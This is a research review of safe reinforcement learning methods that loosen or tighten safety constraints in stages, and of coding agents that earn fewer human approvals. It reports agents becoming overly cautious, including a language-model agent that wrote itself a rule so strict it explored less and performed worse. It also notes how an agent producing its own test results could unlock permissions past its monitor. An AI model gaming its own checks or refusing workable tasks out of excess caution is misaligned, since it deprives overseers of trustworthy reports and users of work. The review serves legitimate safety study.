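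Omi and colleagues report that GPT-2 failed to reach a meaningful reward when trained only on the last instructions, and that the staged version did better. A model that is right with probability $p$ earns $20p - 10$ on average, so random guessing earns zero. If the judge scored each stage by its own instructions, the early part of the staged curve mostly reflects how easy the first instructions were. Only rewards under the last instructions allow a fair comparison. Omi and colleagues don't report how many runs this experiment used.

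In the language model test, the model loses ten points for a wrong answer, which has no other effect because nobody deploys the program. There are no dangerous actions to explore and no training violations to count. The experiment may show that a model learns a complicated rule more easily after a simple one, which is ordinary curriculum learning.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) provides broader evidence for that kind of benefit. It covers direct preference optimization, in which a language model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Ordering the examples from easy to hard made models from three families more resistant to unfamiliar harmful requests and to attempts to bypass their safety training, without reducing their general ability. The training made the examples harder but did not relax any limits on what the models could do.

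### Robots that get more room as they improve

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have replicated the PSL experiments or tested PSL's parts separately. *HASARD* (2025), a set of vision-based tests for safe reinforcement learning, calls research that combines curricula with safe learning "sparse". Its difficulty levels worked as a curriculum in some tasks and kept agents from becoming too cautious. The closest experiments on physical machines keep the safety rules fixed and vary either how much control the learner has or the range of situations it faces.

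Cramer, Jäschke and Trimpe (2025), in *CHEQ-ing the Box*, had a robot arm learn to polish a curved object. A conventional controller shares control with the learning agent, and the arm carries out a weighted average of their actions:

$$a = (1-w)\,a_{\text{controller}} + w\,a_{\text{learner}}$$

Several neural networks estimate the value of the learner's action, and the weight $w$ depends on how much their estimates differ. The controller dominates when the estimates differ widely, and the learner takes over as they converge. Limits on position, orientation, speed and force stay the same throughout, and breaching one ends the episode.

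In simulation, this method averaged 56 failures per run over ten runs. Ordinary reinforcement learning without the limits also learned the task, but failed more than 6,000 times. Cramer and colleagues call this a reduction of three orders of magnitude, though their figures give a factor of about a hundred. With the limits in force from the start and no controller to help, ordinary reinforcement learning did not learn the task, and covered less than half of the polishing path during the first 300,000 steps.

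On a real arm, the method learned to polish well in eight hours with only five failures. The learner's weight was then only about 0.2, and further training did not improve the result, so the real arm never went through the full handover that took place in simulation. Cramer and colleagues did not train an agent with a fixed weight on the real arm, so it is unclear whether the changing weight kept the number of failures low.

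PSL moves to the next stage when the return stops changing, which does not establish that the agent is safe. A method called Curr-ES requires a safety test at each step instead. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, used it to train controllers for a cart that balances a pole and for a four-rotor drone. It works as follows:

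1. A simplified model of the machine supplies a small region of starting states that a basic controller can handle safely.
2. A neural network trains in simulation on scenarios from that region.
3. The program draws new random scenarios and checks for safety violations or poor performance. It adds any failures to the training scenarios and trains again.
4. Once a test finds no failures, the program stretches the region along one axis and returns to step 2. If no network passes in the larger region, the program restores the last one that did and stops stretching along that axis.

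With Curcio and colleagues' settings, a pass means 99 percent confidence that the network fails in at most 1 percent of scenarios. A test of fixed size would need 459 trials without a failure to support that claim. But this confidence applies only to a single test. A program that keeps retraining and retesting has more chances to pass a bad network by luck, so confidence in the final result is somewhat lower.

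The final regions were 6.14 times the original size for the cart and 224.04 times for the drone. If these figures refer to volume, which the method tries to maximize, the difference comes mostly from the number of dimensions. The cart's state has four dimensions and the drone's has twelve, so both regions grew by about 57 percent along each axis on average.

The final networks did not violate the constraints in tests in the enlarged regions. Ordinary reinforcement learning violated them in about 20 percent of scenarios for the cart and 19 percent for the drone. A version with an adjustable penalty for violations violated them in 7 percent for the cart and 54 percent for the drone.

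The final networks also worked on a real cart and a real drone, even with a large fan blowing at them. A first-stage network could not stabilize the cart, and neither of the two first-stage drone networks completed its course in a detailed simulator. Curcio and colleagues conclude that a larger verified region is essential for moving from simulation to reality. But the final networks had also trained for longer and on more varied scenarios, so a network trained on the large region from the start would have been a better comparison. Because all the training took place in simulation, the study does not test whether the sequence prevents harm during learning.

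Other robot researchers tighten the limits during training instead. In *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* (2026), a simulated humanoid learns to get up after a fall. Its joints can at first exert ten times the force of the real hardware, and this limit then drops to the true value. The extra strength, which is possible only in a simulator, helps the robot discover ways to stand up.

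### Coding agents that need fewer approvals

Software agents that edit files and run commands usually ask a person to approve risky actions. Several groups have proposed relaxing this safety rule in stages for agents with a good record. *Soei* (2026) proposes five levels for coding agents, from suggesting changes to merging and deploying code unattended. An agent would need specific evidence to reach each level and would lose the level automatically if its results got worse. Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *The Agentic Company OS*, propose a separate trust level for each of an agent's skills. Neither proposal comes with an experiment.

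*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a working agent that runs scientific computing jobs. The agent can read data and edit files in the user's own folders without asking, but a person must approve every job it submits. The developers say they would need evidence that the agent can do a type of action reliably without correction before letting it do that unattended.

In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested a system that changes its own approval requirements. Hedwig is a coding agent with a small statistical model that predicts when the developer will want to be consulted. Each approval or refusal updates the prediction but doesn't change the underlying language model. After five approvals of changes to a utility file, for example, the agent asks less often about that file. Firm prohibitions stay in place, and developers can withdraw a permission.

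In a small test, Shukla and colleagues gave Hedwig the invented approval histories of a cautious and a permissive developer, then had it carry out 11 write operations for each. It asked for approval six times with the cautious history and four times with the permissive one. Another language model, acting as judge, decided that four of the operations needed the cautious developer's approval. Hedwig asked about all four, while Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, working from written rules, asked about two. The judge required no approvals for the permissive developer, so Hedwig's four requests were unnecessary, and Claude Code correctly made none. The test shows that approval histories affect how often Hedwig asks, but not whether the actions it stops asking about are safe.

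Approvals may be poor evidence of safety. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a review of current practice, discusses a proposal to let an agent perform a type of action without asking once people approve about 95 percent of its requests unchanged. The review traces that threshold to a single practitioner's article and describes it as "stated, not measured". According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests, so a type of action with an average approval rate would already meet the threshold.

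Many of those approvals are probably careless. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests. People also relax the rules themselves. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that new users let Claude Code run with no manual approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and that the share rises with experience.

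In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing manual approval with an automatic safety filter as Claude Code's default on several plans. The filter blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands shown to the testers. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not asked for occurred in 2.4 percent of those with the filter and 6.3 percent of those with manual approval. This evidence is weaker than the test result because the sessions were not a random sample and users chose their own mode. Anthropic changed the default by subscription plan, so the agent did not gain freedom in stages based on its record with each user. Within a session, however, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in total.

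A good record can also go out of date, since an agent may acquire new tools, instructions or memories after earning a permission. In *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) propose that the user set a fixed ceiling $B$ on what the agent may ever affect. If the agent's record supports a wider set of permissions $P$, the system grants only the part of $P$ inside $B$. The user also lists the changes the agent may undergo without losing its permissions, and any other change suspends them.

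Zhang and Zhang prove that the agent's effects then stay within the ceiling, as long as an outside monitor that the agent cannot control checks every action and correctly bounds that action's effects. Without independent evidence, the proof guarantees no tighter limit, because an agent that produces its own test results could use them to unlock everything the ceiling allows.

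## Carrying learned caution from one stage to the next

When a designer replaces one safeguard with another, the agent reaches machine states that it has never been in. If it started each of them with no knowledge, it would have to fall into lava again to learn to avoid it. PSL therefore uses older machine states to set the starting values for new ones. This carries over a learned tendency to avoid hazards, which Omi and colleagues call a *safety bias*. Other researchers carry over a prediction of failure, a whole policy, or a way of working out which task the agent is facing. In every case, caution that prevents accidents at one stage can keep the agent from using a new permission at the next.

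### PSL's two transfer rules

In a small environment, the agent keeps its action values in a table. When it first reaches a new machine state, it fills in the missing values from that state's *ancestors*, the machine states that lead to it:

$$Q_{\text{new}} = \frac{Q^{(1)} + \Gamma\,Q^{(2)} + \Gamma^{2}\,Q^{(3)} + \dots + \Gamma^{k-1}\,Q^{(k)}}{k}$$

Here $Q^{(1)}$ is the value of the same action on the same square in the parent state, $Q^{(2)}$ is its value in the grandparent, and so on through $k$ ancestors. The bias-transfer factor Γ is above 0 and at most 1, and values below 1 give distant ancestors less weight.

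In the bridge safeguard, the state "has bridge" has "has wood" as its parent and "start" as its grandparent. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that stepping onto a certain lava square has a value of −8 in "has wood" and −10 in "start", and that Γ is 0.9. The value in "has bridge" then begins at

$$\frac{-8 + 0.9 \times (-10)}{2} = -8.5$$

The rule divides by the number of ancestors rather than their total weight, so caution weakens as the chain grows, even when all the ancestors have the same value. Five ancestors with a value of −10 each would give the new state a value of about −8.2 if Γ is 0.9, and about −3.9 if Γ is 0.5.

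In the neural-network version, when the agent first reaches a new machine state $q$, PSL moves that state's parameters $\theta_q$ part of the way towards the parent's:

$$\theta_q \leftarrow \theta_q + \Gamma\,(\theta_{\text{parent}} - \theta_q)$$

When Γ is 0.9, a parameter that starts at 0.2 in the new network and is 1.0 in the parent's network becomes 0.92. When Γ is 1, the new network is an exact copy of the parent's. A network's output is not proportional to its parameters, so with Γ at 0.9 the new network may have more or less than nine tenths of the parent's caution.

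Both rules transfer everything the agent has learned, including where the rewards are, because an action value combines task rewards and penalties in one number. Omi and colleagues do not compare different values of Γ.

### The price of unlearning

"Has bridge" is the only state in the bridge safeguard where lava is safe. But the agent learned the values of that state's ancestors when lava brought a penalty, so the starting value of −8.5 reflects a penalty that no longer applies.

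To continue the illustration, suppose that crossing the lava is now worth +5 and that the learning rate is 0.1, so each crossing moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards 5. After $n$ crossings the estimate is

$$Q_n = 5 - 13.5 \times 0.9^{n}$$

This value is −0.23 after nine crossings and first turns positive, at +0.29, after ten. If the alternative is worth 0, an agent that always takes the action with the higher estimate will never cross.

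The PSL algorithm suggests *Boltzmann exploration*, in which the agent chooses at random but favors actions with higher values. A setting called the temperature, $T$, controls how strongly it favors them. With an alternative worth 0, the chance of choosing lava is

$$p = \frac{e^{Q/T}}{e^{Q/T} + 1}$$

| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial chance of trying the lava | About 1 in 4,900 | About 15% |
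| Average number of choices needed for ten crossings | About 6,800 | About 35 |
| Chance of trying lava in "start", where it is still unsafe | About 1 in 22,000 | About 12% |

As the last row shows, a high temperature does not solve the problem, because an agent that discovers the new permission quickly will also keep stepping into lava where it is still dangerous.

Weaker transfer has a similar drawback. An agent that starts a new machine state with a value of 0 for lava will step onto it half the times it could. That would be helpful in "has bridge" but disastrous in "has wood", where lava is still unsafe. The designer would want strong transfer into "has wood" and weak transfer into "has bridge", but Γ is a single number. The designer also knows which permission has changed, and could reset the values of the actions it affects. PSL doesn't do this, and adding it to the neural-network version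 would be difficult because each parameter affects many values.

Omi and colleagues found that PSL obtained about as much reward as ordinary reinforcement learning despite the inherited caution. They do not report how long the agent took to start using each new permission, which would measure this drawback directly.

SOOPER, a method that starts with a safe policy and adds a bonus for exploring, shows a similar trade-off. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) reports that a medium-sized bonus worked best in a simulated cart-and-pole task. With a small bonus, the agent failed to expand the region it could safely use, and with a large one, it explored too much and earned less reward.

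### Learning to predict failure

A *safety critic* keeps caution separate from the task reward. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained a neural network to estimate the chance that an agent will eventually fail if it takes action $a$ in state $s$. The designer does not have to specify which actions are risky, only which states count as failures, such as a robot lying on the ground. The estimate satisfies

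$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) = I(s) + \big(1 - I(s)\big)\,\gamma_{\text{safe}}\;\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{safe}}(s',a')\big]$$

where $I(s)$ is 1 in a failure state and 0 elsewhere, and $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action. Training spreads each failure backwards to the actions that led to it. The discount factor $\gamma_{\text{safe}}$ makes distant failures count for less, so the result is lower than the true probability. With a factor of 0.9, a certain failure 16 steps away scores only 0.185 and would pass a risk threshold of 0.2.

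The critic learns where failures do little harm, such as in a simulator or on a slow-moving robot. The agent practices an easier task there and explores widely, because the critic needs examples of failure. But data from an unskilled agent would make the critic overestimate risk, because a careful step looks dangerous if reckless steps always follow it. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train the critic on data collected while it is already screening the agent's actions. They also favor actions whose predicted risk is just below the threshold, because these give the most information about where the boundary lies.

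In the new task, the critic works as a safety filter:

1. The policy proposes several actions.
2. The filter discards those with a predicted risk above the threshold.
3. The agent picks one of the remaining actions, favoring those its policy rates as more likely. If none remains, it takes the action with the lowest predicted risk.

The agent also learns to propose fewer risky actions, because its training objective includes an adjustable price on predicted risk.

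Srinivasan and colleagues tested this in three simulated environments. Their main comparison was with an agent that had the same practice but no critic.

| Environment | New task | Result while learning the new task |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Reach a goal beyond two lava pits, with random disturbances | Fell in 1% of the time |
| Four-legged robot | Run at 0.4 metres per second after practising at 0.3 | Fell about 5% of the time, a third as often as without the critic |
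| Five-fingered hand | Turn a cube further than in practice | Dropped the cube least often of all the methods, but performed worse than without the critic |

The researchers describe the policy in the cube task as overly cautious. One possible reason is that the larger turns moved the hand into positions it had rarely reached during training, so the critic had little basis for telling safe actions from unsafe ones.

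Raising the threshold would be a simple way to relax protection in stages. In the navigation task, an agent with a threshold of 0.05 took the long way around the pits, while one with a threshold of 0.2 went straight between them. Srinivasan and colleagues compared fixed thresholds rather than raising one during training. A higher threshold would also allow more risk everywhere, whereas the bridge safeguard permits one action that has become safe.

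### A guide that explores safely

Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Training and Transferring Safe Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, transfer a policy that can explore without breaking the safety limit. Their method, SaGui (short for "safe guide"), trains two agents. The *guide* trains in a controlled environment, where violations are acceptable. It gets a reward for moving as far as possible at each step, subject to a cost limit, and does not receive the reward for the later task. The *student* then learns the real task, where violations matter.

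The guide helps the student in two ways. The student earns a bonus for choosing actions that the guide would be likely to take:

$$r' = r + \beta \log \pi_{\text{guide}}(a \mid s)$$

β is an adjustable weight on safety cost, like λ in the method for solving CMDPs, so the longer a student stays within its safety limit, the less it has to imitate the guide.

The guide can also take control. In the more successful version, the student starts each episode, and as soon as the student incurs a cost, the guide takes over for the rest of the episode. This limits the damage but cannot prevent the first unsafe event, so it suits only problems with a cost limit above zero.

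Yang and colleagues tested SaGui in three simulated navigation environments, with ten runs of each method. Only the version just described stayed within the cost limit throughout training. A version that gradually reduced the guide's share of control on a fixed schedule exceeded the limit in the two harder environments, which is evidence for basing the handover on the student's behavior instead.

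Further tests in the simplest environment showed what each part contributes:

- When the student collected all the data, it broke the cost limit early in training.
- When the guide collected all the data, training was safe, but the student did not learn a safe and effective policy of its own.
- With a fixed or steadily shrinking imitation bonus, training was just as safe, but the student improved more slowly.
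- A guide without the reward for moving was safe but covered less ground, and its student took longer to learn.

Yang and colleagues also tried the simplest form of transfer, in which an agent practises safe exploration and then continues with the same network on the real task. This did not make two standard algorithms safer and may have made them worse. They suggest that a trained network has difficulty adapting to a new reward. PSL also reuses old parameters, but it usually keeps the task reward and changes the safety rule, so it may not have the same problem.

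SaGui's results leave out the violations that occurred while the guide was training. That is reasonable if the guide learns in a simulator, but anyone training it on a real machine would need to include them.

SaGui might work better than PSL when a hazard becomes safe. The guide would still avoid the lava, but a student that stayed within its cost limit would be pushed less and less to copy it. Yang and colleagues did not test this, since the hazards in their environments stay dangerous.

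### When caution transfers badly

Excessive caution can stop an agent from learning anything useful. *Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning* (Doan, Le and Ta, 2025) reports an extreme case in grids where an agent must get past lava to reach a goal. The paper tests a method from 2020 that combines action values from earlier tasks into a safety filter. The filter treats an action as unsafe if its value is below the average for that state.

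This rule labels at least one action unsafe in almost every situation. If turning left, turning right and moving forward have values of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8, the filter rejects moving forward, even in the middle of an empty room. In the experiment, it replaced rejected actions 95 percent of the time. The agent stayed near its starting point and earned no reward. Differences between the old and new tasks cannot fully explain this, because two of the three test environments had also supplied data for the filter.

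Doan and colleagues added a second network that learned to group dangerous situations together, so that the filter acted only when the current situation resembled ones that had led to harm before. With this change, the agent explored the whole grid and reached the goal. It had more violations than with the original filter, but far fewer than agents with no protection. The researchers ran each method only three times, and returns varied widely in two of the environments.

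An agent can also become too cautious without any transfer. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) attribute this to *primacy bias*, the lasting influence of early experience. Their agent had to cross an island without entering the water. After some early penalties, it gave low values to actions in every state and ended up moving back and forth between two or three squares. When the researchers included the distance to the nearest water in its input, the agent learned which squares were risky and reached the goal.

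Agents do not usually receive such information, so Mani and colleagues trained a network to predict how many steps away the nearest danger is likely to be. The prediction is an extra input to the policy and does not block any actions. In a task where a simulated hand turns a pen, adding this network to constrained policy optimization reduced the average number of drops during training from 6,667 to 4,797. The average return rose from 4,154 to 7,176.

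The team then moved the network from a button-pressing task to a navigation task. An agent with a frozen copy of the network learned faster than one with no such network, but it ended up performing worse than an agent whose network had trained from scratch on the new task, because the hazards were distributed differently. Of these options, letting the transferred network keep learning worked best. The agent did about as well in the end as with a network trained from scratch, and it met the cost limit sooner.

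Language-model agents can have the same difficulty with written lessons. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 5 worked through a series of machine-learning tasks. On one task, it began with a large set of experiments and had no valid result when time ran out. It then wrote itself a rule to produce a valid result within about three minutes, before any tuning. The rule prevented another empty submission, but the agent explored less and did worse on both later tasks than an agent whose memory was reset between tasks. It made 4 valid attempts across the series, compared with 28 in the reset runs. The lesson was correct, and the harm came from applying it too strongly. This is a single case, however, and the original failure was a missed deadline, not a safety violation.

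### Preparing for many possible tasks

*Meta-reinforcement learning* trains an agent on many related tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. Safe versions also limit violations of safety constraints. In *A CMDP-within-online framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Ding and colleagues (2024) gave what they describe as the first provable guarantees for safe meta-reinforcement learning. Their bounds on lost reward and violations, averaged over tasks, tighten as the tasks become more similar.

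*Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2026) presents a method that becomes less cautious as evidence comes in. Training in a simulator produces one policy that is safe on every task and a set of candidate policies that each work well on some tasks. On a new task, the agent starts with the safe policy, then begins using the most promising candidate in a small share α of episodes, chosen at random.

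The size of that share depends on how much room the safe policy leaves. In this method, a policy is safe if its average safety score is at least zero. Leaving out small terms for estimation error, the first share is

$$\alpha_1 = \frac{v_s}{v_s + 2/(1-\gamma)}$$

where $v_s$ is the score of the safe policy. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a score of 2, this is 2/22, or about 9 percent. The worst possible score for a candidate is −10. Even then, the mixture would average about 0.9, which is still above zero.

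The agent compares its results with those predicted in training. If they match, α rises step by step towards 1. If not, the agent drops the candidate and starts again from the safe policy with the next one. The guarantee covers the average over episodes, so an episode that uses an unsafe candidate can still go badly. This would be acceptable for a budget on wear or energy use, but not for collisions with people.

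Ni and Kamgarpour tested the method in a 7-by-7 grid in which tasks differed only in how often the agent moved in a random direction. On ten new tasks, their method and three alternatives all stayed safe. Theirs lost about half as much reward during learning as the best alternative did.

*Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (Li, Tang and Azizan, 2026) makes safety depend on what the agent has inferred about its task, so the same physical state can be safe under one set of beliefs and unsafe under another. The safety value is the probability of never entering an unsafe state, given the agent's situation and current beliefs. If an action's value is too low, a backup policy chooses a safer action.

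This could make unlearning much faster in the lava example. If the agent considers only two possibilities, that lava is always deadly or always harmless, one safe crossing would show that lava is harmless, whereas the PSL agent in the illustration needs ten crossings. But the filter would block that crossing as long as the agent gave much weight to the deadly possibility, so the agent would first need some other evidence, such as a signal that the rule had changed.

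Li and colleagues tested their method on a simulated two-legged runner with a speed limit. The runner almost never broke the limit and still earned competitive rewards. With a standard method that had no protection, it broke the limit often. Adding a constraint on average cost to that method made violations less frequent, but they were still regular. These results come from only three runs. Within each set of tasks, the speed limit stayed the same and only the rewarded direction or speed changed, so the experiments do not test cases where a state is safe in one task and unsafe in another.

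### How similar the stages have to be

Each method relies on something staying the same between the old setting and the new one.

| Method | What carries over | What has to stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| PSL | Action values or network parameters | Most of what was good or bad in the ancestor states |
| Safety critic | Predictions of failure | The definition of failure and how actions lead to it |
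| SaGui | A policy for exploring safely | Everything that affects safety cost |
| Mani and colleagues | Predicted distance to danger | The form of the agent's input and, if the network is frozen, the pattern of hazards |
| Ni and Kamgarpour | A safe policy and several candidates | The range of possible tasks, with one policy that is safe on all of them |
| Li and colleagues | Safety values and a network that infers the task | The range of possible tasks |

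Srinivasan and colleagues prove that every policy their agent uses in the new task stays within the risk limit, but only under demanding assumptions. The critic's predictions must be exact, and practice must have covered all the states and actions that come up later. Every safe state must have a safe action. Any action that can lead directly to failure must do so with a probability above some minimum. The proof also depends on an unlisted assumption that actions have the same effects as they did during practice. A critic trained on a dry floor can predict the risk there exactly and still underestimate it on a wet floor. The method still worked in one experiment that changed the friction under the robot's feet, but the proof does not cover that case.

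Under SaGui's narrower condition, the guide may ignore any detail of the real task, such as the position of the goal, as long as that detail never affects the expected safety cost of an action. A policy that is safe for the guide is then also safe in the real task. The condition fails if, for example, the new goal lies in a part of the building with hazards that the guide has never encountered.

Most of these methods keep the definition of safety fixed and change the task, whereas relaxing a constraint changes the definition of safety, so some of the transferred caution will be wrong. This mistake doesn't cause violations, because an agent that avoids harmless lava loses reward but breaks no rule. Tightening a constraint can cause them, because an agent that learned to cross lava freely will keep doing so after lava is forbidden, until it unlearns the habit.

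## Experiments with a teacher that chooses when to change the protection

In PSL, the designer decides when one stage ends and the next begins. Turchetta and colleagues gave that decision to a second program, the *teacher*. It monitors the learning agent, or *student*, and improves its timing from one student to the next. Their method, Curriculum Induction for Safe Reinforcement Learning (CISR), keeps students safe with automatic rescues, and the teacher chooses which kind of rescue applies at each stage.

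### How a rescue changes the task

The designer supplies a fixed list of interventions. Each intervention $i$ has a set of trigger states $D_i$ and a *reset distribution* $T_i$, which gives the probability that a rescue puts the student in each safe state. The interventions exist only during training. For example, a motion-capture system that prevents collisions in a laboratory is unavailable when the robot operates elsewhere.

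Outside the trigger states, the environment behaves normally. Inside them, the student's action has no effect and the rescue determines the next state:

$$P_i(s' \mid s,a) = \begin{cases} P(s' \mid s,a) & \text{if } s \notin D_i \\ T_i(s' \mid s) & \text{if } s \in D_i \end{cases}$$

The student earns no reward for a step in which a rescue happens. That alone might not stop it from relying on rescues, so each stage is a constrained Markov decision process with two limits, or *tolerances*:

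$$\mathbb{E}[\text{failures per episode}] \le \kappa_i \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{rescues per episode}] \le \tau_i$$

The student's algorithm penalizes exceeding either limit, with an adjustable weight like λ in the standard method for CMDPs. The student learns where the trigger states are only from the rescues.

### Two conditions for safety

Turchetta and colleagues prove one condition for safety after the teacher is gone and another for safety during learning.

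Let κ be the limit on failures in the original task. A policy that keeps within both limits of a stage is also safe without the teacher if

$$\tau_i + \kappa_i \le \kappa$$

The reason is that an episode unfolds exactly as it would without a teacher until the first rescue. A student on its own can therefore fail in only two ways. Either it enters a trigger state at some point, or it fails without ever entering one:

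$$P(\text{failure}) \le P(\text{enters a trigger state}) + P(\text{fails without entering one}) \le \tau_i + \kappa_i$$

If the original task tolerates failure in 5 percent of episodes, a stage that allows an average of 0.03 rescues and 0.02 failures per episode is strict enough. The condition is cautious because it counts every episode with a rescue as one that would have ended in failure. However, it applies only to policies that meet the stage's limits, and a student may finish training without finding such a policy.

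Safety during learning depends on where the triggers are. If $D$ is the set of unsafe states, the condition is

$$D \subseteq D_i \quad \text{and} \quad P(s' \mid s,a) = 0 \;\text{ for all } s \notin D_i,\; s' \in D \text{ and every action } a$$

The trigger states must include every unsafe state and every state from which a single step could lead to one. A student must then pass through a trigger state before reaching an unsafe one, and the rescue always moves it from there to a state outside the trigger set. This works for any policy, even a random one, so an untrained student is as safe as an expert. The difficulty is that the designer must know which states are one step from an unsafe state.

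### How the teacher decides

Training runs in blocks of a fixed number of steps. At the end of each block, the teacher tests the student under the current intervention and measures its average return and how far its average number of rescues exceeds $\tau_i$. The teacher switches to the next intervention when the return is above one threshold and the excess is below another.

This test is stricter than PSL's, which a student could pass even after settling on a bad policy. When a CISR student moves on, it keeps its policy and value estimates. The only thing reset is the internal state of the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the network's parameters.

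A teacher that can switch $K$ times needs to choose $K+1$ interventions and two thresholds for each switch, which makes $3K+1$ numbers. Turchetta and colleagues find good values with *Bayesian optimization*, a method for problems in which each trial is expensive:

1. Train some students with different settings and record how well each performs at the end, without rescues.
2. Fit a statistical model that predicts the final return for any setting, along with the uncertainty of the prediction.
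3. Pick the setting with the highest sum of predicted return and a margin for uncertainty, so that untested settings also get a chance.
4. Train new students with that setting, add the result to the data, and repeat from step 2.

The teacher therefore learns across students. Within one student's training, it only applies the sequence and thresholds it already has.

### Crossing a frozen lake

The first test was a harder version of Frozen Lake, a standard grid game. The student has to reach a goal on a 10-by-10 map crowded with dangerous squares. A move goes as intended 80 percent of the time and sideways otherwise. Reaching the goal earns 6 points, every other step costs 0.01, and entering a dangerous square ends the episode. The teacher could switch twice and had three interventions to choose from:

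| Intervention | Distance from danger at which it triggers | Where the student returns | Rescues allowed per episode, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft reset 1 | 1 square | Where it was one step earlier | 0.1 |
| Soft reset 2 | 2 squares | Where it was one step earlier | 0.1 |
| Hard reset | 1 square | The start | 0 |

Turchetta and colleagues tuned three teachers independently and had each train ten new students. They compared these students with others trained with one intervention throughout, with no intervention, or by an earlier kind of teacher that works out the best stage from scratch for every student.

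| Training | Success rate after training | Failures per student during training |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned teacher | 96.0% | 0 |
| Soft reset 1 only | 85.0% | 0 |
| Soft reset 2 only | 82.7% | 0 |
| Hard reset only | 0% | 0 |
| Earlier kind of teacher | 57.4% | 0 |
| No intervention | 76.8% | 3,076 |

Each student trained for 110,000 steps, so those without protection failed about once every 36 steps. No student with any form of rescue failed, as the second condition predicts. Safety during training therefore can't be attributed to tuning the teacher, since any of the three interventions provided it alone. The tuned teacher did raise the success rate from 85 to 96 percent.

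Students under the hard reset went back to the start after every mistake and did not explore enough to reach the goal. With a soft reset they could reach it, but because a mistake set them back only a step, they learned to count on a second chance and their progress stalled. The tuned teacher began with a soft reset and switched to the hard one once the students had learned where the goal was. The earlier kind of teacher did worse because it spent part of each student's training trying out the interventions.

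The tuned teacher also beat training without protection by a wide margin. This is probably because a fall without protection ends the episode, whereas a student with a soft reset continues from almost the same place and sees more of the map.

### Landing a spacecraft

In the Lunar Lander simulation, the ground is rugged and changes every episode, except for a flat landing pad in the middle. The student senses its position but not its distance from the ground, so it can reliably land safely only on the pad.

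The trigger states form a funnel above the pad, which extends from −0.2 to 0.2 on a map that runs from −1 to 1. To either side of the pad, a rescue happens when the craft's height $y$ and horizontal position $x$ satisfy

$$y \le a\,\big(|x| - 0.2\big)$$

The "narrow" funnel has $a = 20$ and the "wide" one has $a = 0.5$. If the craft is 0.05 beyond the edge of the pad, the narrow funnel triggers a rescue at a height of 1, but the wide funnel triggers one only at a height of 0.025. Directly above the pad, both interventions trigger a rescue when the craft is moving or tilting too much for its height. A rescue stops the craft, sets it upright and, if it has strayed to the side, moves it back inside the funnel.

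The teacher could switch once. Turchetta and colleagues tuned it on standard students and then used it, without retuning, on students with noisy position sensors and students with a smaller neural network. Each cell gives the percentage of successful landings after training, then the number of failures per student during training:

| Training | Standard students | Noisy sensors | Smaller network |
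|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned teacher | 89.2%; 1.7 | 83.4%; 2.6 | 92.1%; 1.9 |
| Narrow funnel only | 72.7%; 0.9 | 63.2%; 1.8 | 81.7%; 1.3 |
| Wide funnel only | 79.2%; 3.5 | 78.8%; 4.2 | 72.2%; 3.5 |
| No intervention | 88.5%; 1,251 | 86.0%; 1,696 | 94.5%; 1,175 |

These averages cover three separately tuned teachers, so they differ slightly from the figures for this experiment given earlier.

The funnels do not fully satisfy the condition for safety during learning, and a few students still crashed or flew off the map. But any type of rescue cut failures by a factor of several hundred. As in Frozen Lake, the rescues provided most of the safety, and the tuned sequence improved the final policy. Standard students with the tuned teacher landed successfully about as often as those without protection, and 10 percentage points more often than those with only the wide funnel.

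The tests on other students suggest that a designer can reuse a tuned teacher, though success was two to three points lower than without protection. The noise had a standard deviation of 2.5 percent of the pad's width, and the teacher still used the craft's true position to decide on rescues. The researchers also trained the noisy students for a third longer and allowed larger penalties for exceeding the limits, so the transfer involved more than reusing the teacher's settings.

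### Why the two sequences run in opposite directions

In Lunar Lander, the best teacher started with the narrow funnel and switched to the wide one. This relaxed the constraint, because the student could then go further from the pad and closer to the ground before a rescue. In Frozen Lake, switching from soft to hard reset meant that each mistake set the student back further. The switch also tightened the rule by cutting the permitted number of rescues from one in ten episodes to none.

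Both sequences begin with the rescue that makes the goal easiest to find and end with conditions closer to those without a teacher. The narrow funnel keeps the craft near the pad, where it can practise landing, but also keeps it from seeing most of the map. The soft reset lets the student travel through the whole grid but spares it the consequences of errors. In each case the first stage misrepresents part of the task, and the second stage corrects this.

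The safety condition is another reason to end Frozen Lake with the hard reset. A student that meets the soft reset's limit may still need one rescue in every ten episodes, and each rescue could be a failure once the teacher is gone. Unless failures that frequent are acceptable in the original task, only the hard reset is strict enough to ensure safety without the teacher. A designer who knew only that protections should loosen over time might have put the two resets in the wrong order.

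### What it costs to tune a teacher

The failure counts above exclude the students that Turchetta and colleagues used to tune each teacher. For Frozen Lake, they used 30 students, ten with random settings and 20 with settings chosen by the optimizer. For Lunar Lander, where results vary more from student to student, they used ten students per setting. Four initial settings and ten further rounds therefore took 140 students and 210 million training steps, compared with 1.5 million steps for a single student.

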